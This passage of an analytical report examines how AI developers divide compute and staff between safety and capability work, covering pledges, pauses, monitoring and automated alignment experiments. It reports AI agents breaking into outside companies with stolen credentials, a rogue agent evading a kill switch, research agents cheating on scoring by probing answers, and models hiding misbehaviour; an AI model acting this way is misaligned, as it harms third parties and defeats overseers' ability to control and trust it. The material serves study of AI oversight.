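This comparison could show a change that would not appear in a safety share. Suppose a company keeps 10% of its researchers on safety, and AI doubles the output of each capability researcher but raises the output of each safety researcher by only 20%. The safety share stays at 10%, but safety output falls by 40% relative to capability output. Chan and colleagues think a gap in this direction is possible because progress in safety is harder to measure. For example, an AI system that hides its misbehaviour can make a safety method look successful.

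Another proposal is to record how researchers spend their time. This would help address Anthropic's objection that its safety work is spread across many teams. If 1,000 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they do as much safety work as 100 full-time specialists, but a count of job titles would miss this work. The records would need a clear definition of safety work, though, or engineers would have to guess how to classify an afternoon spent fixing a bug.

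Chan and colleagues also suggest measuring the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Anthropic's September report has some figures of this kind. Infobae lists coverage, latency and escalation rate, which are roughly how many of the agents' actions a monitor sees, how quickly it responds and how often it refers a case for further review. Knowing that the monitor fully covers the company's main internal platform is more informative than knowing its compute bill, but this figure is for only one platform and doesn't measure how many harmful actions the monitor let through.

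In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) seek a definition of capability work that governments or companies could use to limit the compute that goes to improving AI. They would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, because companies under a limit would have an incentive to relabel their research. They also ignore activities that need little compute. Both choices make sense for a limit, but they would make estimates of the share of resources that goes to safety less accurate, since some safety work would count as capability work and some would not count at all.

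Compute outside the capability category includes serving customers as well as safety work. Dean and Larsen give two example disclosures. In the one without any limit, capability research takes 66% of compute. In the other, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%, leaving 29% for safety and everything else. Most of the compute freed by a 46-point cut in capability research could therefore go to serving customers.

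### The missing division among projects

A company that tests one product thoroughly and barely looks at another can report the same safety share as a company that tests both adequately. In the three-project example in the section on portfolio theory, the company had 20 units of safety work, and the best mixture left a total hazard of 0.0465. Spending all 20 units on the safest project would have given the same safety share but a total hazard of 0.121, hardly better than the 0.13 with no safety work.

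Anthropic's 6% figure is for safety compute across the whole company, and the Glass.ai count is a total of people across four companies. The prospectus does not separate safety from other costs, so it cannot show how the company divides safety spending among models.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the chip-hours of every workload, with details such as its type and the model involved. Their sample log includes entries for several models, and a company with such a log could add up the safety compute for each one. But Dean and Larsen's example disclosures combine the entries into a few broad categories, so the public would not see the totals for each model.

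Companies can reasonably object to publishing this data, because competitors would infer from a sudden increase in testing of an unreleased model that a launch was close. Chan and colleagues suggest giving commercially sensitive figures only to auditors or key government officials. They also suggest that governments collect some of the data confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Auditors could look at individual projects, but an industry total would hide differences between companies as well as between projects.

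Safety work that protects several models is harder to divide among them. Suppose a company builds one filter for five models, but its log assigns each workload to a single model. The company must either credit the filter to one of them or list it separately, and either way some models will look more neglected than they are. To avoid this, it would need to record which models each piece of safety work protects and estimate how well. It could test a filter already in use on each model, but it would have to guess how much alignment research will help a model that does not exist yet.

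## Promised and actual shifts of resources, 2023 to 2026

A safety share measured at one moment cannot show how easily a company could change it. Several shifts of resources that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised or announced since 2023 give some evidence on this. In August 2026, OpenAI moved a large amount of compute from one class of models to others within a week, while Anthropic took months that year to move a few dozen technical staff to safety work. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies or their former employees, and it concerns resources much more than risk.

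### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, and Jan Leike, a researcher, led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later both leaders resigned, and the company dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

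*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, reported that the team never got close to 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it received compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In April 2026, The New Yorker put the team's share at 1 to 2%.

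Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who leave a company unhappily may exaggerate its faults. But they risked losing valuable shares by speaking, and Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

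The pledge was also ambiguous. According to one source, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, and it could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The example below applies these readings to an invented company that has 100 units of compute a year when it makes the pledge and triples that amount every year.

| Year | All compute | Safety share at 20 units a year | Safety share at 5 units a year | Safety share at 2, 2, 2 and 14 units |
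|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Even on the most generous reading, safety gets 80 of the 4,000 units the company uses over the four years, or 2%. The promise covers a fraction of the compute the company had at the start, so its share of the total shrinks as the company grows. On the last reading, a team that received 1 or 2% in its first year might not yet have had grounds for complaint.

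In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said it had committed at least 20% of its secured computing resources to AI safety over several years, and had always meant this for safety work across the company, not for one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But in that announcement OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, a much narrower purpose than AI safety in general.

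The broader reading makes the promise easy to keep. In its fourth year, the invented company uses 2,700 units of compute. If the AI agents it monitors use a tenth of this, and monitoring adds 20% to their use, monitoring takes 54 units in that year alone. That is almost three times the 20 units that the less generous readings require over all four years. The company could fulfil its promise without any research on superintelligence. On this reading, nobody can say that OpenAI has broken the promise until July 2027, when the four years end.

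The team could have used chips from the same pool as everyone else, so technical obstacles do not explain the refusals. Kahn's sources said that only Sutskever had enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for the team's compute, despite the public promise.

After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development and less on theoretical work for future ones. This approach moves safety work from shared research to individual projects, though the total amount of safety work could still have grown.

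### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

No staff or chips had to move that day, but Anthropic had removed a rule that might have forced it to move them later. This weakened its option to stop, because it relaxed one of its stopping criteria, which Adner and Levinthal advised setting in advance.

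Competition explains the change fairly well, which is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' race model. A company that is two weeks ahead will fall behind if it pauses for two months. If it expects its rivals to be less careful, it may think pausing would make the world more dangerous.

Anthropic nevertheless held back its Mythos model from February to June of the same year, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. The delay began in the same month that the company weakened its promise to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A voluntary delay can protect people as well as a compulsory one while it lasts, but employees and outsiders have weaker grounds to object if the company ends it early.

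### OpenAI restricts its newest models

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI startup. The AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the startup's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The day before, OpenAI had shut down the service that supplies isolated workspaces for training. It later restored the service with restrictions, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

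A second restriction followed on 7 August. Early tests suggested that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the company moved it into more secure computing environments. According to figures OpenAI later published, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the restriction. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

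These percentages also show roughly how the chips were divided. If Astra-class models initially had a share *a* of the chips, then 0.172 × (1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*, so *a* is about a quarter.

| Chips, with the total before the restriction set at 100 | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

OpenAI reassigned about 15% of the chips in these workloads in a week, and only about 2% dropped out of use. The company considers this a sign of flexibility. The Next Web concludes, less flatteringly, that the compute simply went to other uses. It also notes that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025.

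The restriction could still have reduced risk. A company is probably safer if it does the same amount of work with weaker models and keeps its strongest one in a more secure place, even if all its chips stay in use. But the figures compare models rather than purposes, so they don't show whether safety research received any of the chips.

OpenAI also began to use more compute for monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If a group of agents uses 100 units of compute, the monitors use about 20 more, or roughly a sixth of the total. Unlike a research project, which ends, monitoring uses compute for as long as the agents run.

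Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had shifted 5 to 10% of its compute to safety. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips, even 5% is equivalent to about 85,000 H100s. However, most of this compute may be what the monitoring uses. If the monitored agents use a quarter of all compute, a 20% overhead amounts to 5% of the total, and if they use half, it amounts to 10%. In that case, OpenAI could have made the whole shift without giving alignment researchers any more chips.

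Later that month, OpenAI went further by pausing the testing and training of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and delaying its release. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, approved of the decision and said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that the company had thought it was ready for this model and was no longer sure. The pause came three weeks after Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

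### Anthropic moves 150 product engineers

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. Its staff had discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Constantin reported that when OpenAI announced its first pause in mid-August, Anthropic saw no need to pause its own training. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said that about 150 product engineers were working on security, reliability and privacy instead of their usual work.

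The engineers who moved were close to 3% of the company's employees. Only some of their new work was safety work, because reliability work mostly keeps a service running and privacy work mostly protects customers' data. If the engineers were divided equally among the three areas, about 50 moved to safety work.

The engineers also came from product work, so the move mostly affected customers, who got some features late or not at all. Capability research could continue with the same staff. The other source of resources in Gan's model is capability research, and taking resources from it also gives safety researchers more time. Anthropic began doing this in the autumn.

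### The announcement of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei rejected a complete stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that companies now needed to slow down enough to develop AI safely.

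Amodei said that no actual or suspected security incident had caused the delay in pre-training Anthropic's next AI model. Anthropic will postpone the start again if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Small-scale research and development continues in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Over the previous few months, the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. More than 100 others are to follow, including some senior technical leaders. Both Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and Mynavi News describe this second transfer as still in progress, although the headline of Mathur's article suggests it has already happened.

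A hundred people is nearly as many as the 119 safety staff in Glass.ai's disputed count, but only about 2% of the company's employees. The departures may affect teams that train models more than that percentage suggests, because the people leaving those teams include leaders.

Anthropic has also set up computing clusters with tightly restricted access and now requires staff to use them to train and run its most sensitive models. It is revising its training data and replacing some outside software with its own. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

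Scripps News reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models while safety and security catch up, and that Amodei called the resulting delays costly. Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. The pause cannot cover all releases, because the company released updates to its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

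### What six weeks costs

How much the delay hurts Anthropic depends on what its competitors do. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would cut a three-month lead by about half. But OpenAI had lost time to its own safety problems that autumn, about six weeks by the estimate of a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI hardly changes.

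The six-week delay may also set the next model's capabilities back by less than six weeks, because researchers keep running small experiments in the meantime and the January training run can use whatever they discover.

According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but funds tracking MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares that day. The rise therefore shows little about what investors thought of the delay. Many investors may also have known about it already, since Anthropic's October prospectus mentioned a decision to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft.

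The same blog points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training run begin. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pre-training one set of models and be moving on to their later training, as it would have done anyway. To outsiders, an ordinary gap between training runs would look much like a delay.

There are reasons to think the delay is real. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, and even Tech Trenches concludes from this that something changed. Hundreds of employees would presumably notice if nothing had, and some might tell a journalist. Outside evaluators who work inside the company could also check, but Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that companies are giving them less than the employee-like access they promised. These reasons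 give weaker support to the stated motive, because Anthropic could have planned part of the gap for other reasons and still have told the truth about the dates.

It is also unclear whether any chips were moved to safety work. A postponed training run frees the compute reserved for it, but Mathur and Mynavi News give numbers for staff and weeks and none for compute moved to safety. The freed chips could have gone to customers or to the later training of existing models, much as OpenAI's went to other models in August.

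### Fourteen days for safety work

Anthropic will also test a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but it may use it for security, alignment and safety work once the model is cleared for internal use. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with much greater capabilities.

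The rule is unusual because it briefly gives safety researchers a better tool than capability researchers have. This advantage matters more as AI systems do a larger share of safety research. The length of the head start depends on how quickly the company clears the model. If clearance takes ten days, safety researchers have the model to themselves for four.

The rule slows capability research very little. Suppose a new model makes that research 30% faster than the previous one. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would take 14/1.3 = 10.8 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets them back about three days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back 14 to 21 days.

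Most of the benefit would come from what people learn about the model while they wait. If they discover on the tenth day that the model hides its mistakes, it will not yet have had a chance to influence its successor. A test that takes a month would finish too late under the 14-day rule.

Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work. For example, its engineers might use the new model to repair reinforcement learning tasks so that models stop learning to cheat on them. This would improve alignment and probably also make the next model more capable. If the two benefits were equal, the engineers could not use the model this way during the waiting period under the convention behind the company's published safety share, but they could under a looser one.

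### Compute, people, knowledge and time

These episodes allow a rough comparison of how quickly companies can move different resources.

| Resource | Fastest shift in these episodes | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | OpenAI took 59% of the chips from one class of models within a week | Competing uses and secure clusters |
| People | Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff in a few months | Learning new work and leaving old work unfinished |
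| Knowledge | None | Someone has to produce it first |
| Calendar time | Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks with one decision | Rivals that keep working |

Compute is the easiest resource to move, as long as senior managers agree. The Superalignment team had to apply for flex compute and was refused, while senior managers imposed the Astra restriction themselves and it took effect within days. Security measures may make compute harder to reallocate in future. If a company runs its most dangerous model only on restricted clusters, researchers who want to study that model have to compete for those clusters, even when chips are idle elsewhere.

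People take longer, particularly if they have to learn alignment research. Suppose someone's output in a new job rises steadily from zero to full over 12 weeks. If they return to their old team after six weeks, they will have done the equivalent of 1.5 weeks of full work. If they stay for a year, they will have done 46 weeks' worth. Temporary transfers are therefore wasteful unless the new job is close to the old one.

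Anthropic's delay makes some of its transfers less disruptive. Pre-training specialists have less to do when no large run is under way, so November was a good time to borrow them. The pre-training team will want them back in January. If they return as soon as the run begins, the safety teams will lose them just when they have become useful, and will need them again before the following model. The manufacturers Repenning studied had the same problem when they moved engineers to whichever product was most urgent.

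AI agents may make it easier to move people between capability and safety work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that hiring managers at the company increasingly value judgment and independence over field-specific technical knowledge. At OpenAI, the internal channels where researchers used to ask colleagues for help have gone quiet, perhaps because they ask AI instead. Someone new to a safety team could also ask AI for help.

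People who supervise agents are hard to spare. By August, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, and Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck. An engineer who moves to safety work therefore takes away the attention that kept several agents useful, which increases both the safety team's gain and the old team's loss.

The Superalignment team published its experiments on having weaker models control stronger ones, and these remained available after OpenAI dissolved the team. But the team's unfinished research depended on people who had left or had to start other jobs. At least six other safety researchers left OpenAI in the months around the resignations of Sutskever and Leike.

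Anthropic may be able to improve the security of its weights considerably in six weeks, because engineers already know a good deal about protecting computer systems. Similar progress on alignment is less likely because, as Toner told WBOI, there is no settled science of how to develop these systems safely. If Anthropic meets its security goal in January but not its alignment goal, it will have to decide whether to wait for research with no clear end date.

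A chief executive can quickly decide to delay a project, but the company cannot get the time back. The value of a delay also depends on the other resources available. Without extra people or compute, six weeks would give Anthropic's safety teams six more weeks of their usual work. The transfers of people and compute let them do more in that time.

### Resources announced and risk removed

Most of these announcements describe inputs, such as chips, people and weeks. Gan's model offers a rough estimate of how much a delay could reduce risk. In the model, a lab that uses 5% of its compute for safety gains 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month. A six-week delay therefore adds about 0.12 units, which lowers the hazard from the lab's later models by about 11%. If the lab uses 14.8% of its compute for safety, the hazard falls by about 15%. The danger of running its existing models for another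 six weeks must be subtracted from these reductions. Because the model uses probabilities taken from other sources, the estimate shows only that a six-week delay is more likely to remove a tenth of the risk than most of it.

Pausing agents that are already running reduces risk sooner than postponing a pre-training run. OpenAI's agents could not break into anything through a service that the company had switched off. Postponing a pre-training run delays any danger the future model may pose, but reduces it only if the company learns something in the meantime.

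The count of 18,000 security fixes comes closer to measuring results than the other figures do, but the value of the fixes depends on how serious the flaws were and how many remain. Even one remaining flaw can be enough for a skilled attacker. Engineers can estimate how many remain by having a second team search independently. Suppose that team finds 5,000 flaws, of which 4,500 are already on the first team's list. The first search then probably caught about 90% of all flaws, so there were about 20,000 in total and about 2,000 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams would tend to miss the flaws that are hardest to find.

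A count of incidents is no better as a measure of progress. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic found its own three cases because staff reviewed old test runs. A company that puts more people on security will probably find more incidents at first and may appear to be becoming more dangerous, while a company that has stopped looking will report fewer.

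Headcounts and compute budgets include the people and chips used to build a safeguard even if the safeguard fails. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, wrote in The Atlantic that a "kill switch" had failed to stop a rogue agent. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his argument that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear and uses far less redundancy than industries such as nuclear power.

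Anthropic's decision in January will provide somewhat better evidence. Another delay would hurt the company more than the first, and would suggest that it takes its higher standard seriously. Starting on time would be harder to interpret, because the company might have either met its standard or lowered it. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough.

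## Experiments on what extra safety spending buys

OpenAI showed in August 2026 that a company can reassign chips within a week, but chips make AI safer only if researchers can turn them into results. The most direct test would be to give some safety teams extra compute and compare them with teams that got none, but no developer appears to have published such a test. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents worked on a problem within a fixed budget, since agents turn compute into research with little human help. The agents made rapid progress at low cost on alignment problems that had a numerical score, but very little progress on two research questions that had no such score.

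### Nine agents and one training problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. This setup stands in for people training AI systems smarter than themselves, which they may eventually have to do. The weak model's answers contain mistakes. If the strong model copies them all, it ends up no better than the weak model, but ideally it would do as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

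The score, called the performance gap recovered, is

(student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

where the best possible result is the student's own after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the best possible result is 80%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the technical details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days, or about 800 hours in total, proposing ideas, testing them and sharing the results on a forum. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap. The whole effort cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

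The agents had an advantage because they started with working code for the researchers' methods and had more time. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, their time would have cost about $17,000. So the two efforts may have cost similar amounts, even though the agents worked far more hours.

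The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some cheated. One trick was to change a single answer and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks they found. They disqualified the entries they caught and recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new data.

The methods had mixed results on new data. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task, which was still twice the human result. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the result improved by half a point, which could have been chance.

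Anthropic's announcement calls the method in that last test the agents' most effective. Wen and colleagues call it one of the best, and the technique they name had recovered only 78% in the original task. They suspect they applied it badly. Either way, the compute produced no measurable improvement on the one commercial model they tried, and companies pay for safety research mainly to protect the models they sell.

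The nine agents also made much less progress without different starting points, because they soon settled on similar ideas. They still recovered nearly three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

### Ten alignment failures

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced a few kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents ten failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

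For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then tested the model on three to five public tests and scored the method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it had closed on each. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

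The agents found a fix for each of the ten failures. According to Anthropic, the fixes closed 26% to 96% of the gap. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked towards only one test, their gains did not carry over to other tests, so a company needs several good tests of each failure before it can usefully spend compute this way.

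Twenty-eight safety researchers, averaging 2.5 years in the field, also proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not improve them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how well that method works. For example, if 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the distance and random error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would appear to close about 63%. The human ideas were also easy to beat on three of the seven failures, where none of them both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

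The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

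Each agent in the search cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip that trained the small model. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 a researcher could earn in eight hours. In another 30 runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea and did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. For problems like these, a safety team would probably gain more by assigning its people to other work.

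Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a company's actual work. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the method about 15,000 times as efficient as its usual procedure, but that procedure has to address many more problems than these ten, and Sonnet 5 was directly trying to raise the model's audit score.

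The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the evidence better because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors graded the results as they would conference submissions.

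Both questions bear on safety. One was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model becomes less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as in the August study, and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and separate funds for experiments.

The AI systems reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, which included repairing faulty computing setups and running hundreds of experiments. The human authors thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own, but they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

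The agents gave up on good ideas too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tested several possible alarms on small or artificial datasets, found that they failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could work. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious weaknesses in the drafts, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

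Neither agent spent half of its $3,000, so a larger budget would have made no difference. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the full amount in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses and had little left to test the one it chose. Its paper had many of the same flaws. Extra compute did help when agents used it to reason for longer at each step. These agents wrote better papers than those in earlier trials. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively expect that even longer reasoning would help, but that more days or a larger budget would not.

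Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The leaders could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they plan to repeat the study with newer models.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems' research judgment is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. A Claude model that knew how each session ended then compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best model from November 2025 51% of the time, and those of the best model from April 2026 64% of the time. Since Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, these figures don't show that the models have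 better judgment overall. But the improvement suggests that the failures Kirgis and colleagues found may not last long.

### Why a clear score matters

The August agents used the same model as the rejected papers, so the main difference was probably the task. With a reliable score, an agent can try many ideas and keep the best. If each idea has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 150 works is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. Without a score, an agent that picks one of its 150 ideas at random has a 2% chance of picking one that works.

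An unreliable reviewer is more dangerous. Suppose a reviewer accepts every idea that works, but also 5% of those that don't. If three of 150 ideas work, the reviewer accepts those three and about seven that don't, so roughly 70% of the accepted ideas are wrong. Ten times as much compute would produce ten times as many accepted ideas, but roughly 70% would still be wrong unless the company improved the reviewer.

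*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many tasks in alignment research are hard for people to judge, so AI agents could make systematic errors that nobody notices, even if they are not trying to deceive anyone. A company might then release a dangerous model because it believes it has solved alignment.

Test scores can also miss serious problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a case in which Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a model that was still in training, although the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents working to improve those scores would have had no reason to fix this. The paper also warns that training on tasks with checkable answers may make AI systems better at capability research than at alignment research. If so, a company that gave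 both kinds of research the same extra compute would speed up capability research more.

Chen and colleagues could test an idea in little more than half an hour, but some failures take much longer to appear. If a model misbehaved only after working on its own for two days, an agent with 48 hours could test one fix instead of dozens. The team expects alignment research to continue in such cases, but possibly more slowly than capability research.

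If Anthropic spent $360 million on safety compute in the first half of 2026, as in the hypothetical calculation from its prospectus, the same money would pay for 20,000 experiments like the one in April. The company would probably run out of problems with trustworthy scores long before it ran that many. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

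*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create new tests for AI systems and found that humans were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that agents were not good enough at finding where another agent had cheated. So a company that moves chips to safety may first need to move some of its best researchers there, to build tests that make the chips useful.

### When safety scores follow capability

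A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) count work as safety research only if it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. A method that only makes a model smarter does not qualify, even if the model then makes fewer accidental mistakes.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how well existing safety benchmarks reflect this distinction. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, a weighted sum of its results on 12 capability tests, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

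MT-Bench, a set of conversations then commonly used as an alignment test, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.62. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench followed general capability more closely than the capability tests typically followed each other. A company could have trained a larger model, reported a better alignment score and presented it as safety progress, which is what the paper's title refers to.

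These results are two years old, and neither test measures deception or resistance to misuse. A correlation across models also cannot show what caused it. Larger models may be safer because they are more capable, or because the companies that can afford them also do more safety training.

A later audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), partly separated these explanations. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation between capability and safety varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks. Models from different organisations had different safety scores even when their capability scores were similar. This suggests that what a developer does about safety matters, and that making a model more capable does not by itself make it safe.

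*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports sycophancy scores for two generations of Google's Gemini models, with higher scores being worse. In the Gemini 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In the next generation, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Both improved, and Pro went from scoring worse than Flash to scoring slightly better. Google may have changed its training, but the audit could not confirm this.

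Other evidence suggests that safety is partly independent of capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general improvement would predict. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that some safety properties improve as models grow, some get worse, and many stay flat or give mixed results. It also cites an experiment in which removing about 3% of a model's parameters badly weakened its safety without making it much less useful.

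None of these studies directly measures how much a company's safety work spills over into its capability research. The August study comes closest, because it tested models before and after a safety fix and found that their capabilities stayed largely the same. But it covered only three kinds of ability and excluded methods that did clear damage. The April experiment probably had more spillover. Its score measured how accurately a model judged chatbot answers, and a team that only wanted a better product would also want that accuracy.

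### What spillovers do to a safety share

The meaning of a safety share depends on spillovers in both directions. Let *s* be the share of research compute that goes to safety. Suppose a unit of safety work also does the job of *u* units of capability research, and a unit of capability research does the job of *v* units of safety work. Then

effective safety work = *s* + *v*(1 − *s*)

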